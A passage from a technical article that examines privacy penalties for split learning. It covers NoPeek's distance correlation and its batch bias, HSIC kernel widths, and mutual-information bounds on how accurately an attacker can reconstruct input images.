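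Split learning creates a problem that a penalty cannot solve by itself. The device starts sending representations with the first batch, before the penalty has had time to change the encoder, and a server could store those early messages and attack them later. NoPeek therefore begins with a burn-in phase, in which the device works alone and sends nothing. It looks for a table of representations $Z$ that maximises

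$$f(Z)=\mathrm{DCOR}(Z,Y_{\text{true}})-\mathrm{DCOR}(Z,X),$$

so that $Z$ stays related to the labels and becomes less related to the images. Each iteration multiplies the current table by a matrix built from the images and labels, $Z_t=HZ_{t-1}$, and needs no gradient from the server. Joint training starts from the result. Vepakomma and colleagues found this phase crucial for preventing reconstruction in the first epochs, and a trained encoder no longer needs it.

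Burn-in requires the device to hold the labels, which the device does in most forms of split learning. The update changes the representations rather than the encoder's weights, so the encoder still has to learn to produce similar representations. If it doesn't learn to do this well, the first messages could reveal more than the burn-in score indicates.

The formulas in both papers need some care. Vepakomma and colleagues print an expression for distance correlation alongside the NoPeek code. With one image per row, its numerator is $\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}ZZ^{\top})$, which is the sum of squared covariances between pixels and features, up to a constant. This numerator results from using squared distances in step 1, and it is zero for the four-point encoder. The code, however, takes the square root of each squared distance, so it computes distance correlation itself.

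The slip matters more in the 2019 paper, where Vepakomma and colleagues use this expression to argue that minimising distance covariance also minimises a product of Kullback-Leibler divergences, which measure how different two distributions are. That argument would apply at best to linear dependence. It also equates the determinant of a covariance matrix with a cross-entropy, and the two are not equal in general, so the argument gives no reason to expect that a low distance correlation protects the input.

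### One square root more or less

Authors who penalise "distance correlation" do not always minimise the same quantity. NoPeek's code takes the square root of the average product in step 3 and returns $\mathcal{R}_n$, which is 0.56 for the four points. Liu and colleagues omit that root from SiftFunnel's formula, so their penalty is $\mathcal{R}_n^2$, or 0.31. The 2019 forerunner of NoPeek describes its loss as the logarithm of distance correlation, although its printed formula has no logarithm.

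All three decrease together, so the difference lies in how hard each one pushes. By the chain rule,

$$\nabla\mathcal{R}=\frac{1}{2\mathcal{R}}\,\nabla\mathcal{R}^2,\qquad \nabla\log\mathcal{R}=\frac{1}{2\mathcal{R}^2}\,\nabla\mathcal{R}^2 .$$

The table gives the strength of each gradient as a multiple of the gradient of $\mathcal{R}^2$:

| Penalty | at $\mathcal{R}=0.8$ | at $\mathcal{R}=0.5$ | at $\mathcal{R}=0.1$ |
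|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathcal{R}^2$ (SiftFunnel) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $\mathcal{R}$ (NoPeek's code) | 0.63 | 1 | 5 |
| $\log\mathcal{R}$ (2019 description) | 0.78 | 2 | 50 |

At moderate scores, $\mathcal{R}^2$ and $\mathcal{R}$ are nearly interchangeable, but near zero they differ as $\rho^2$ and $|\rho|$ do. The slope of $\mathcal{R}^2$ typically shrinks as the encoder approaches independence, so the task loss dominates and training ends with some dependence left. The slope of $\mathcal{R}$ keeps its size until the score reaches zero. The logarithm has no lower limit, so its slope keeps growing as the score falls and can outweigh the task loss.

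A constant slope can make training jump back and forth around zero. At exactly zero, the chain rule multiplies an infinite factor by a zero gradient, and software returns an undefined number that can ruin the weights. Adding a small constant under the root prevents this. Step 1 has a similar problem, because every image is at distance zero from itself and a root has infinite slope there. NoPeek's code sets a minimum value for the squared distances before taking their roots.

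A value of $\lambda$ chosen for one version does not transfer directly to the other. At $\mathcal{R}=0.1$, a weight of 1 on $\mathcal{R}$ gives the same gradient as a weight of 5 on $\mathcal{R}^2$.

### Independent data that score close to 1

The distance correlation computed on a batch may never come near zero, even for an encoder that hides everything. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *The distance correlation t-test of independence in high dimension*, generated 30 pairs of independent random vectors, whose true distance correlation is zero, and computed the ordinary distance correlation from the sample. It was 0.43 with one coordinate per vector, 0.97 with 64, and 0.9995 with 4,096, the number of pixels in a 64-by-64 greyscale image.

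This happens because distances in high dimension become almost equal. The squared distance between two random vectors is a sum with one term per coordinate. When the coordinates are independent, the sum grows in proportion to their number, but its random variation grows only with the square root of that number. For vectors of 4,096 independent coordinates spread uniformly between 0 and 1, the typical distance is about 26.1, with a standard deviation of about 0.24.

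Suppose all the images are exactly $\alpha$ apart. Centring then gives

$$A_{kk}=-\frac{n-1}{n}\,\alpha,\qquad A_{kl}=\frac{\alpha}{n}\quad(k\ne l).$$

If all the representations are $\beta$ apart, $B$ has the same pattern with $\beta$ in place of $\alpha$. The two tables are proportional, so the score is exactly 1. Nearly all the agreement comes from the diagonal, which records only that each image and each representation is at distance zero from itself. Even in the four-point example, the diagonal contributed 11.25 and the other twelve entries contributed $-2.25$, for a total of 9.

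This can send training in the wrong direction. When the images are all $\alpha$ apart, step 3 reduces to

$$\mathcal{V}_n^2(X,Z)=\frac{\alpha\,\bar b_{\cdot\cdot}}{n},$$

where $\bar b_{\cdot\cdot}$ is the mean of the table of distances between representations. Which representation belongs to which image makes no difference, and shuffling them would leave the score unchanged. The gradient can only change the overall arrangement of the representations. In a batch of 64, equally spaced representations score 1, while representations gathered at two points, 32 at each, have $\mathcal{R}_n^2=1/\sqrt{63}\approx0.13$ and $\mathcal{R}_n\approx0.35$. The representations could be independent of the images in both cases, so the fall from 1 to 0.35 need not mean that the encoder hides more.

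Real photographs are less extreme. Overall brightness and large areas of background make some pairs much further apart than others, so the distances vary and the tables hold real information about dependence. Larger batches help too. For independent data, Székely and Rizzo show that the expected value of $\mathcal{V}_n^2(X,Z)$ is

$$\frac{n-1}{n^2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X-X'\rVert\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z-Z'\rVert ,$$

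so going from 64 images to 512 reduces this false covariance about eightfold. But a reported score means little without the batch size and some idea of what independent data would score. This applies to NoPeek's drop from 0.6 to 0.22. It also applies where distance correlation only measures a leak, as when Abuadbba, Kim and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Use Split Learning on 1D CNN Models*, used it to judge how much a split network revealed about patients' heart signals. A simple check is to shuffle the representations among the images and compute the score again. Whatever remains after shuffling is mostly bias.

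### A corrected estimate and its cost

A different way of centring removes the bias from the covariance. Székely and Rizzo (2013), in *Partial Distance Correlation with Methods for Dissimilarities*, set the diagonal to zero and adjust the divisors for the missing entries:

$$\tilde A_{kl}=a_{kl}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{j}a_{kj}-\frac{1}{n-2}\sum_{i}a_{il}+\frac{1}{(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{i,j}a_{ij}\quad(k\ne l),\qquad \tilde A_{kk}=0 .$$

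With $\tilde B$ defined in the same way, the corrected squared distance covariance is

$$\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\sum_{k\ne l}\tilde A_{kl}\tilde B_{kl} .$$

Its expected value is exactly the population's $\mathcal{V}^2(X,Z)$ for any batch of more than three images. Dividing by the corrected variances, as in step 4, gives an estimate of $\mathcal{R}^2$ that lies between $-1$ and 1. An equivalent but less compact correction gave $-0.09$ for the independent vectors of 4,096 coordinates, compared with 0.9995 from the ordinary estimate.

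The corrected estimate also comes with a scale for judging small values. For independent data in high dimension, Székely and Rizzo show that it is approximately normal around zero, with standard deviation

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\nu-1}},\qquad \nu=\frac{n(n-3)}{2}.$$

For a batch of 64 this is about 0.023, so a corrected score of 0.03 is well within what chance would produce.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off on a single small batch. On the four points, the corrected score is $-0.5$, but the true value is $9/29$ if the four values are equally likely. The average over many batches comes out right, and for the covariance this holds exactly.

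For training, it is enough that the bias-corrected distance covariance is correct on average. Its gradient points, on average, towards lower true dependence, and the noise from individual batches largely cancels over many batches. Dividing by the variances to get a correlation brings back a small bias. The corrected score can be negative, so the penalty has to use the squared form rather than NoPeek's square root. It is also better not to replace negative scores with zero, because then nothing would cancel the positive errors.

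Both versions need the distance between every two images in the batch, so the computation grows with the square of the batch size. A batch of 64 has 2,016 pairs, and one of 512 has 130,816. In the ResNet-18 set-up, where each representation has 262,144 features, computing the table of distances for a batch of 64 takes about half a billion multiplications. Vepakomma and colleagues point to faster estimators, which project the data onto $K$ random lines and take time proportional to $nK\log n$ for $n$ images. NoPeek's published code builds the full tables, which is reasonable for ordinary training batches, but the computing time becomes a burden with the larger batches that would reduce the bias.

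### HSIC

The Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, HSIC, follows the same plan with similarities in place of distances. A kernel $k(x,x')$ is a function that measures how similar two inputs are and acts as an inner product in some space of features, often an infinite-dimensional one. With one kernel $k$ for images and another, $\ell$, for representations,

$$\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)=\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')\,\ell(Z,Z')+\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')\,\mathbb{E}\,\ell(Z,Z')-2\,\mathbb{E}\,k(X,X')\,\ell(Z,Z'').$$

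On a batch, the ordinary estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n^2}\,\mathrm{tr}(KHLH),\qquad H=I-\tfrac1n\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^{\top},$$

where $K$ and $L$ are the tables of similarities, $\mathbf{1}$ is a column of ones, and multiplying by $H$ on both sides does the double centring. If the kernels are plain inner products, HSIC is the sum of squared covariances and detects only linear dependence. With a characteristic kernel, one rich enough to tell any two distributions apart, HSIC is zero only under independence. The usual choice is the Gaussian kernel,

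$$k(x,x')=\exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x-x'\rVert^2}{2\sigma^2}\right),$$

which is characteristic for every width $\sigma$.

Statisticians developed distance covariance and machine-learning researchers developed HSIC, and for some years the connection between them was unclear. Sejdinovic, Sriperumbudur and colleagues (2013), in *Equivalence of distance-based and RKHS-based statistics in hypothesis testing*, settled it with a kernel built from distances to an arbitrary fixed point $x_0$:

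$$k(x,x')=\tfrac12\big(\lVert x-x_0\rVert+\lVert x'-x_0\rVert-\lVert x-x'\rVert\big).$$

With this kernel on both sides, $\mathcal{V}^2(X,Z)=4\,\mathrm{HSIC}(X,Z)$. The kernel's first two terms each depend on only one of the inputs, so double centring removes them and leaves $-\tfrac12$ times the centred distance. The product of two such tables is therefore a quarter of the product in step 3. For the four points, HSIC is $9/64$, a quarter of $9/16$. Normalisation cancels the factor, so the score is again $9/29$.

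Distance correlation uses a kernel that its inventors chose in advance, and it has no width to set. Vepakomma and colleagues present it as simpler than HSIC because it has no kernel to choose or tune, but other choices are possible. Sejdinovic and colleagues show that raising the distances to any power $q$ between 0 and 2 gives another measure of the same type, and that some powers detect dependence better than the usual $q=1$. At $q=2$ the kernel becomes the plain inner product, so the score misses nonlinear dependence, as does the expression printed for NoPeek.

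With the Gaussian kernel, the choice of width can decide the result. Here is normalised HSIC for the four points, with the same $\sigma$ for $x$ and $z$:

| $\sigma$ | 0.1 | 1 | 2.5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normalised HSIC | 1.00 | 0.46 | 0.02 | 0.0001 |

The encoder and the attacker's ability to reverse it are the same throughout. If the kernel is very narrow, every point resembles only itself, so both similarity matrices are close to the identity and any batch of distinct images with distinct representations scores 1, as in the problem of equal distances. If the kernel is very wide, it is nearly a parabola over the whole range of the data, and the score approaches squared correlation, which is zero here. Székely and colleagues proved a general form of this second limit in 2007. For any weight function with a finite integral, including the one for a Gaussian kernel, the normalised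 score of two scalar variables tends to $\rho^2$ as the data are scaled towards zero. They chose a weight with an infinite integral to avoid this.

A common default is to set $\sigma$ to the median distance between points. Here the median is 2.5, which gives a score of 0.02. With a penalty at that width, this encoder would appear almost harmless.

With a fixed width, the encoder can also lower the penalty just by shrinking its features. Suppose $\sigma=1$ for both variables and the encoder divides $z$ by ten. HSIC without normalisation falls from 0.076 to 0.0025, although $z$ reveals just as much to an attacker. Normalisation helps only partly, as the score still falls from 0.46 to 0.25. Recomputing the width from each batch prevents this, because $\sigma$ then shrinks with the features, but it does not make the default width a good choice.

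Liu and colleagues cite this sensitivity to kernel width as their reason for preferring distance correlation in SiftFunnel, and they raise the same objection to BiDO, a defence that uses HSIC. The objection is fair when the width is badly chosen. A defender can reduce the risk by summing HSIC scores over several widths, since a dependence missed at one may show up at another. Distance correlation has no kernel width to choose, but small batches bias it as they do HSIC. The corrected centring removes this bias from both.

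## What mutual information says about reconstruction error

A low enough mutual information $I(X;Z)$ between the input $X$ and its representation $Z$ guarantees that every attack makes an error of at least a certain size, which a low distance correlation does not. However, ordinary encoders are deterministic, so they always map the same image to the same representation, and for such encoders $I(X;Z)$ is either infinite or nearly useless as a training signal.

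### Why a deterministic encoder needs noise

Suppose a pixel $X$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the encoder sends $z=x/1000$. If we divide the range of $z$ into $n$ equal cells, anyone who knows $x$ knows which cell $z$ is in, so $X$ and $Z$ share at least $\log_2 n$ bits. Since $n$ can be as large as we like, $I(X;Z)$ is infinite. *Minimal Achievable Sufficient Statistic Learning* (2019) uses this argument for deep networks in general. Amjad and Geiger (2018) prove in *Learning Representations for Neural Network-Based Classification Using the Information Bottleneck Principle* that with continuous inputs and common smooth activations such as tanh, the mutual information is infinite for almost every choice of weights. It can be finite with ordinary ReLU layers, because they can map a whole range of inputs to zero.

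Mutual information can be infinite even when an attacker can recover very little of the input. For example, if an encoder sends only a photograph's average brightness, its output has infinite mutual information with the photograph, because brightness is a real number with infinitely many digits, yet an attacker learns almost nothing else. A penalty that is infinite for nearly all weights also cannot guide training, because it assigns them all the same value.

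Stored images have finite precision, so there are only finitely many of them. *How Does Information Bottleneck Help Deep Learning?* (2023) makes this assumption because it matches real computers and keeps the information finite. Once $x$ is known, a deterministic encoder leaves no doubt about $z$, so $H(Z|X)=0$ and

$$I(X;Z)=H(Z)-H(Z|X)=H(Z).$$

But $H(Z)$ depends only on which images share a representation. If every image has its own, then $H(Z)=H(X)$ whatever the weights are. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) notes that this is the case for activations such as tanh. For a training set of 50,000 different images, the value is $\log_2 50{,}000\approx15.6$ bits whether $z$ is the whole photograph or a serial number. As Amjad and Geiger point out, it changes only when two images merge into one representation or separate again. Its gradient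 is therefore zero almost everywhere and provides no signal for gradient descent.

Adding noise solves both problems. If the phone sends $Z=f_e(X)+N$, where $N$ is random noise with a continuous distribution, the mutual information is finite, and it falls smoothly as the encoder moves two images' features close enough for the noise to blur them together. *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (Goldfeld, van den Berg and colleagues, 2018) used noisy layers to make $I(X;Z)$ measurable. *From Prompts to Responses* (2026) builds noise into divided language models as a defence. A small added module computes a mean and a spread for each feature, draws a random value from them, and passes on a version decoded from that draw.

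The noise protects privacy only if it is added to the representation that leaves the device. If engineers add it only when they compute the penalty, the attacker still receives the clean representation, and the finite score applies only to a noisy version that was never sent. Rounding the features into bins only for the calculation has the same problem. Binning also makes the value finite, but the result depends on the bin width, and on a finite dataset it is still piecewise constant.

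### One pixel with Gaussian noise

The link between bits and error is exact in one simple case. Let $X$ be a Gaussian pixel with mean 0 and variance 1, and let $Z=X+N$, where $N$ is independent Gaussian noise with variance $s^2$. The best reconstruction is $\hat{x}=z/(1+s^2)$, and

$$I(X;Z)=\tfrac12\log_2\!\Big(1+\frac{1}{s^2}\Big),\qquad \mathbb{E}(X-\hat{X})^2=\frac{s^2}{1+s^2}=2^{-2I(X;Z)} .$$

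| Noise variance $s^2$ | 100 | 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual information (bits) | 0.007 | 0.5 | 1.73 | 3.33 |
| Smallest squared error | 0.990 | 0.5 | 0.091 | 0.0099 |

Each extra bit of mutual information divides the mean squared error by four, which raises PSNR by about 6 dB. An encoder cannot hide a leak by making its features larger. If it multiplies the pixel by 10 while the noise variance stays at 1, the mutual information rises from 0.5 to 3.33 bits, the same as if the noise variance had fallen to 0.01.

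For $d$ independent pixels of this kind, the smallest possible average error is $2^{-2I/d}$, which depends only on the number of bits per pixel value. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 values, so a representation could carry 1,536 bits about it while keeping the average error at least 0.5. But if the encoder uses all 1,536 bits on the tenth of the image that shows a face, each value there gets 5 bits and has an error of about 0.001. The other values have an error of 1, so the average is 0.9. By this measure the image is better protected than it was at 0.5, although the face is almost perfectly visible.

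### The conditional-entropy bound

Xia and colleagues prove a bound that extends the Gaussian result to other distributions. It uses differential entropy, written $h$, which replaces the sum in $H$ with an integral over a probability density and can be negative. Let $\Sigma_z$ be the covariance of the images that could have produced a given $z$, and let $\xi$ be the smallest mean squared error per pixel value that any attack can reach. The proof has four steps:

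1. The best guess is the mean of the images that could have produced $z$, so $\xi=\mathbb{E}\,\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)/d$.
2. Among all distributions with covariance $\Sigma_z$, the Gaussian has the largest entropy, so $h(X|Z=z)\le\frac12\ln\big((2\pi e)^d\det\Sigma_z\big)$.
3. The determinant is the product of the eigenvalues of $\Sigma_z$ and the trace is their sum. A geometric mean never exceeds an arithmetic mean, so $\det\Sigma_z\le(\mathrm{tr}(\Sigma_z)/d)^d$.
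4. The logarithm is concave, so averaging over $z$ gives $h(X|Z)\le\frac d2\ln(2\pi e\,\xi)$.

Rearranging, with entropies in nats,

$$\xi\;\ge\;\frac{1}{2\pi e}\,e^{2h(X|Z)/d}\;=\;\frac{e^{2h(X)/d}}{2\pi e}\,e^{-2I(X;Z)/d}.$$

For the Gaussian pixel, the two sides of the bound are equal. The bound holds even against an attacker with unlimited computing power who knows the encoder and the full distribution of images. It assumes that $X$ has a density. It also limits only the average error over images, so an attack can reconstruct particular images far more accurately.

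Confusing discrete entropy with differential entropy breaks the guarantee. *On the Inference (In-)Security of Vertical Federated Learning* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the second form of the bound to protect a company that shares representations of its customers' data. The paper treats the trained encoder as fixed and sets $h(Z|X)=0$. That is correct for discrete entropy, but the differential entropy of a known value is minus infinity. With continuous data, $I(X;Z)$ is therefore infinite, and the bound guarantees only that the error is at least zero.

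The opposite mistake is to use discrete entropy in the formula, which can give a lower bound above the true error. If an encoder sends the photograph unchanged, the discrete $H(X|Z)$ is zero and the formula gives a minimum error of $1/(2\pi e)\approx0.059$, although the true error is zero. Xia and colleagues write $\mathcal{H}$ throughout, but it must mean differential entropy for the bound to be correct. Their own decoder attack on an undefended classifier reached an error of 0.0014, below this supposed minimum, on CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 photographs in ten classes.

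### When the bound is empty

If the images that could have produced $z$ form a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance for every $z$, the bound equals the geometric mean of that covariance's eigenvalues, while the true error is their arithmetic mean. A single direction with no variance, such as a corner pixel that is black in every image, makes the bound zero. Near-duplicate pixels can bring it close to zero. If two neighbouring pixels each have variance 1, their difference has a standard deviation of 0.001, and the encoder sends nothing, the attacker's error is 1 but the bound is only about 0.001.

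Photographs have this problem throughout, because neighbouring pixels largely determine one another and the images lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Bourne and Allison (2026), in *From Pixels to Privacy-Sensitive Features*, found a way to calculate with such data. They study the recovery of training images from a finished model, but the step from bits to error is the same. In the analysis only, they add a little random noise, called dither, to the image, apply the bound to the result, and subtract the dither's variance at the end. They use Gaussian dither. With uniform dither one grey level wide, and pixel values between 0 and 1 in steps of 1/256, the same method gives

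$$\xi\;\ge\;\frac{2^{2H(X|Z)/d}}{2\pi e\cdot256^2}-\frac{1}{12\cdot256^2},$$

where $H$ is now the ordinary discrete entropy in bits. Suppose photographs carry 3 bits of real information per 8-bit pixel value, a plausible figure for small ones, and the encoder again sends nothing. The guaranteed error is 0.000056, or about 42 dB, which would be a nearly perfect copy. For pixels with a standard deviation of 0.2, the true error would be 0.04.

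Bourne and Allison recover much of this loss by rotating the image so that each new coordinate mixes all the old ones, then applying the bound to small blocks of coordinates. The mixed coordinates are close to Gaussian, where the bound is tight. When the attacker learns nothing, the guaranteed root-mean-square error on four image datasets is 87% to 91% of the error from guessing the average image. But everything the attacker learns could concern a single block, so the calculation must apply the full $I$ to every block of $k$ coordinates, which multiplies each block's guaranteed squared error by $2^{-2I/k}$. For a representation that carries 1,000 bits, this factor is 0.64 if the block is the whole 3,072-value image and less than one in a billion if $k=64$. Small blocks therefore help only when few bits leak, and Bourne and Allison limit the leakage by adding noise at every training step.

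Both forms of the bound also depend on the entropy of the images themselves, which nobody knows exactly. Xia and colleagues call this entropy intractable to calculate and use a chosen constant instead. Their score can therefore rank encoders trained on the same data, but it cannot guarantee any particular error. They trained encoders with noise variances from 0.01 to 0.3 and found that a decoder's error rose roughly exponentially with the score. This supports the ranking, although more noise would have raised the error even if the theory were wrong. Bourne and Allison instead estimate the entropy from sample images, with an estimator that tends to underestimate it, and subtract a margin so that the guarantee holds with 95% confidence.

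### Fano's inequality and exact recovery

SiftFunnel's theory uses discrete entropy throughout, which avoids the infinities. Let $P_e$ be the probability that a reconstruction differs from the original in at least one pixel value, and let $|\mathcal{X}|$ be the number of possible images. To correct a reconstruction, it takes at most one bit to say whether it is right and, if it is wrong, at most $\log_2|\mathcal{X}|$ more bits to name the right image. With the data-processing inequality, this gives

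$$H(X|Z)\le H(X|\hat{X})\le 1+P_e\log_2|\mathcal{X}|,\qquad\text{so}\qquad P_e\ge\frac{H(X|Z)-1}{\log_2|\mathcal{X}|}.$$

This is a simplified form of Fano's inequality, and Liu and colleagues use it to argue that lowering $I(X;Z)$ makes inversion harder. In the example with four photographs of Ann and Ben, the encoder sends only the name, so $H(X|Z)$ is 1 bit. The lower bound on the attacker's failure rate is then zero, although the attacker actually fails half the time. If the encoder sends the wrong name in a quarter of cases, the bound rises to 0.41 and the true failure rate to 0.625.

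The larger problem is that $P_e$ counts any imperfect copy as a failure. Suppose an encoder drops the lowest of the eight bits in each of an image's 3,072 values, and those lowest bits are random. Then $H(X|Z)$ is 3,072 bits, $\log_2|\mathcal{X}|$ is 24,576 bits, and the bound guarantees that attackers fail at least 12.5% of the time. They actually fail almost every time, because they would have to guess 3,072 random bits correctly. Yet an attacker who guesses halfway between the two possible levels for each value gets an image with a PSNR of 54 dB, which looks identical to the original.

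Liu and colleagues say that the inequality also covers looser criteria, such as perceptual similarity, if $P_e$ is redefined to match. The formula does not survive that change. If a picture counts as a success when only the lowest bits are wrong, the attacker in the example always succeeds, but the formula still gives a failure rate of at least 12.5%. It leaves out the uncertainty that remains after a success. If $M$ different images would count as a match, the corrected bound is

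$$P_e\ge\frac{H(X|Z)-1-\log_2 M}{\log_2|\mathcal{X}|-\log_2 M}.$$

In the example, $\log_2 M$ is 3,072 bits and the bound is vacuous, as it should be. For face recognition, $M$ would have to be the number of images that people would recognise as the same person, and no one has a usable estimate of that number.

The entropy of the images also limits this bound. If photographs have only 3 bits of entropy per 8-bit value, the original formula cannot guarantee a failure rate above 3/8, even for an encoder that sends nothing. Liu and colleagues also propose a difficulty score proportional to $H(X|Z)/(H(Z)^{k_1}\delta^{k_2})$, where $\delta$ is the average number of non-zero features and $k_1$ and $k_2$ are unspecified constants. Fano's inequality does not imply this formula, so the score is best read as a rule of thumb.

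### The information bottleneck and the least a task needs

A defender who wants a low $I(X;Z)$ still has to leave the server enough to work with. The information bottleneck objective puts the two aims together:

$$\min\; I(X;Z)-\beta\, I(Y;Z),\qquad \beta>1 .$$

The objective rewards information in $Z$ about the answer $Y$ and penalises all information about the input $X$. The usual classification loss, cross-entropy, is an upper bound on $H(Y|Z)=H(Y)-I(Y;Z)$, so dividing the objective by $\beta$ gives essentially the penalised loss with $D=I(X;Z)$ and $\lambda=1/\beta$.

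$Z$ carries at least as much information about $X$ as about $Y$, so $I(X;Z)\ge I(Y;Z)$. When the image determines the answer, an encoder that sends only the answer makes the two equal. Under this objective, the ideal encoder therefore sends only the answer for any $\lambda$ below 1 and sends nothing for any $\lambda$ above 1. *Caveats for information bottleneck in deterministic scenarios* (2018) shows that the solutions stay close to one point even when the image only nearly determines the answer. Any gradual trade-off between accuracy and privacy that engineers see when they vary $\lambda$ must then come from the limits of real encoders and the approximations used for $I(X;Z)$.

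The minimum information a classifier needs about an image is very small. A perfect classifier for ten equally common classes needs $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits per image. For the 530 people in FaceScrub, a collection of celebrity photographs, it needs $\log_2 530\approx9.05$ bits if each person is equally common. Imperfect classifiers need less. Xia and colleagues' undefended network classified 91.86% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, which requires at least 2.7 bits by the full version of Fano's inequality, applied to the class instead of the image. An uncompressed CIFAR-10 image has 24,576 bits. In the Gaussian formula, 3.3 bits spread over 3,072 values would leave the attacker's error above 99.8% of the variance.

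### Why a shallow encoder sends far more

Xia and colleagues note that the encoder that would reach this minimum gives every image of a class the same representation, so $H(Z)=H(Y)$. But such an encoder has already done the classification, and the server would only have to look up the name of the class. In their main experiments, the device ran the first two convolutional layers of VGG11, a small image classifier. These layers account for about a tenth of the computation. Each output at that depth depends on a small patch of the image. A patch of fur isn't enough to tell a cat from a dog, so the encoder has to pass on details that later layers might combine with the rest of the image.

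More layers bring the encoder closer to the minimum only if images of the same class end up with similar representations. Goldfeld and colleagues found that $I(X;Z)$ falls during training in noisy networks because of this clustering. Once the spread within a class is small compared with the noise, $z$ contains little information about the image beyond its class. Some architectures hinder this clustering. In *Partitioning for Intrinsic Model Inversion Resistance in Collaborative Inference*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) reconstructed images accurately from the last of a vision transformer's six layers. Each layer of that network carries 256 vectors describing patches of the image, plus the one used for the decision. Skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output, also slow the loss of information because they make layers nearly reversible.

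That study proposes measuring the clustering directly. Let $R_c^2$ be the mean squared distance between the representations of class $c$ and their average, taken for the most spread-out class, and let $D$ now stand for the number of features. Then

$$H(X|Z)\ge H(X)-H(Y)-\frac{D}{2}\ln\!\Big(2\pi e\,\frac{R_c^2}{D}\Big)-\kappa,$$

where $\kappa$ corrects for finite precision. The bound rises as $R_c^2$ falls, and Liu and colleagues use a sharp change in $R_c^2$ to choose where to split the network. On four vision models, splitting there gave more than four times the reconstruction error of a shallow split. The bound still contains the unknown $H(X)$, and $\kappa$ grows with the number of features and the precision of each, so it can easily cancel everything else. $R_c^2$ is therefore more useful for comparing split points than for guaranteeing an error.

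## Estimating mutual information during training

A penalty on $I(X;Z)$ needs a value and a gradient for every training batch. If the device adds noise, so that $Z$ has a density, the definition becomes

$$I(X;Z)=\mathbb{E}\left[\ln\frac{p(z|x)}{p(z)}\right]$$

in nats, where one nat is about 1.44 bits. The numerator is easy for a defender who chose the noise. With Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on every feature, $p(z|x)$ is a Gaussian centred on $f_e(x)$. The denominator is the density of representations over all the images the device might ever see, and nobody can calculate it.

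Estimators differ mainly in how they avoid computing $p(z)$ exactly, which determines whether the estimate is an upper or lower bound on the true value. A defender wants an upper bound, because reducing it reduces the maximum possible leakage, whereas reducing a lower bound may leave the leakage unchanged.

### A fixed prior

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016), in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*, replace $p(z)$ with a simple distribution $r(z)$, the prior, which they fix in advance as a standard Gaussian. Write $\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,r)=\mathbb{E}_p\ln(p/r)$ for the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is never negative. Then

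$$I(X;Z)=\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big)-\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z)\,\|\,r(z)\big)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_x\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(z|x)\,\|\,r(z)\big).$$

The right-hand side is an upper bound for every encoder, and the gap is the divergence between the true distribution of representations and the prior.

For each feature $k$, the encoder outputs a mean $\mu_k$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_k$, and the device sends $z_k=\mu_k+\sigma_k\varepsilon_k$, where $\varepsilon_k$ is fresh standard Gaussian noise. The divergence for one image is then

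$$\tfrac12\sum_k\big(\mu_k^2+\sigma_k^2-1-\ln\sigma_k^2\big).$$

Suppose an image gives one feature a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. That feature contributes $\tfrac12(4+0.25-1+1.386)\approx2.32$ nats, or 3.34 bits. Raising the standard deviation to 1 reduces the contribution to 2 nats. Also moving the mean to 0 reduces it to zero, because the feature then has the same distribution as the prior and carries no information about the image.

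Each batch takes one training pass, in which the encoder computes means and deviations, the device draws one $z$ per image, the server's layers make their predictions, and the loss adds $\lambda$ times the average divergence. Because the noise enters as $\sigma_k\varepsilon_k$, gradients flow through the draw to the encoder. The method needs no second network, and its computation grows only linearly with batch size. Alemi and colleagues write $\beta$ for the penalty weight, whereas *Deep Variational Multivariate Information Bottleneck* (2023) puts $\beta$ on the label term, so a large value there means a weaker penalty.

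The encoder learns how much noise to add, so a small $\lambda$ gives little protection. When Alemi and colleagues trained an encoder on handwritten digits, the noise shrank towards zero as $\lambda$ did, making the encoder almost deterministic. Above about $\lambda=0.01$ the error rate rose sharply, which they attribute to the information falling below the $\log_2 10\approx3.3$ bits needed to identify a digit. Accuracy was best when the bound on the information was between 10 and 100 bits.

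Averaging predictions over twelve draws of $z$ for the same image improved accuracy a little at intermediate weights. In split inference, the attacker would receive all twelve draws. For a Gaussian pixel of variance 1 with noise of variance 1, one draw carries 0.5 bits about the pixel and twelve carry $\tfrac12\log_2 13\approx1.85$ bits. The bound covers a single draw, so a phone that sends the same photograph repeatedly, with new noise each time, leaks more than the training score indicates.

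The bound can also be far too high. For example, a camera might report whether anyone is in the room by sending $+3$ or $-3$, each half the time, with noise of variance 1. The mutual information is about 0.99 bits, but the divergence from the prior is 4.5 nats, or 6.5 bits. If the camera divides both signal and noise by $\sqrt{10}$, the bound falls to 1.66 bits, although the server and the attacker learn exactly what they did before. Training can find this rescaling because it doesn't affect task performance. The bound is still too high after rescaling because a single Gaussian does not fit two separate clusters well. A fixed prior therefore puts some pressure on the encoder to merge classes that the server needs to tell apart.

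### Gaussian clusters and the CEM algorithm

Conditional entropy maximisation (CEM), the method of Xia and colleagues, models the representations as several clusters. Let $\Sigma_p$ be the covariance of the noise, $\pi_j$ the share of images in cluster $j$, and $\Sigma_j$ the covariance of the noiseless features within it. Then

$$I(X;Z)\;\le\;\mathcal{L}_C=\sum_{j=1}^{k}\pi_j\left(-\ln\pi_j+\frac12\ln\frac{|\Sigma_j+\Sigma_p|}{|\Sigma_p|}\right),$$

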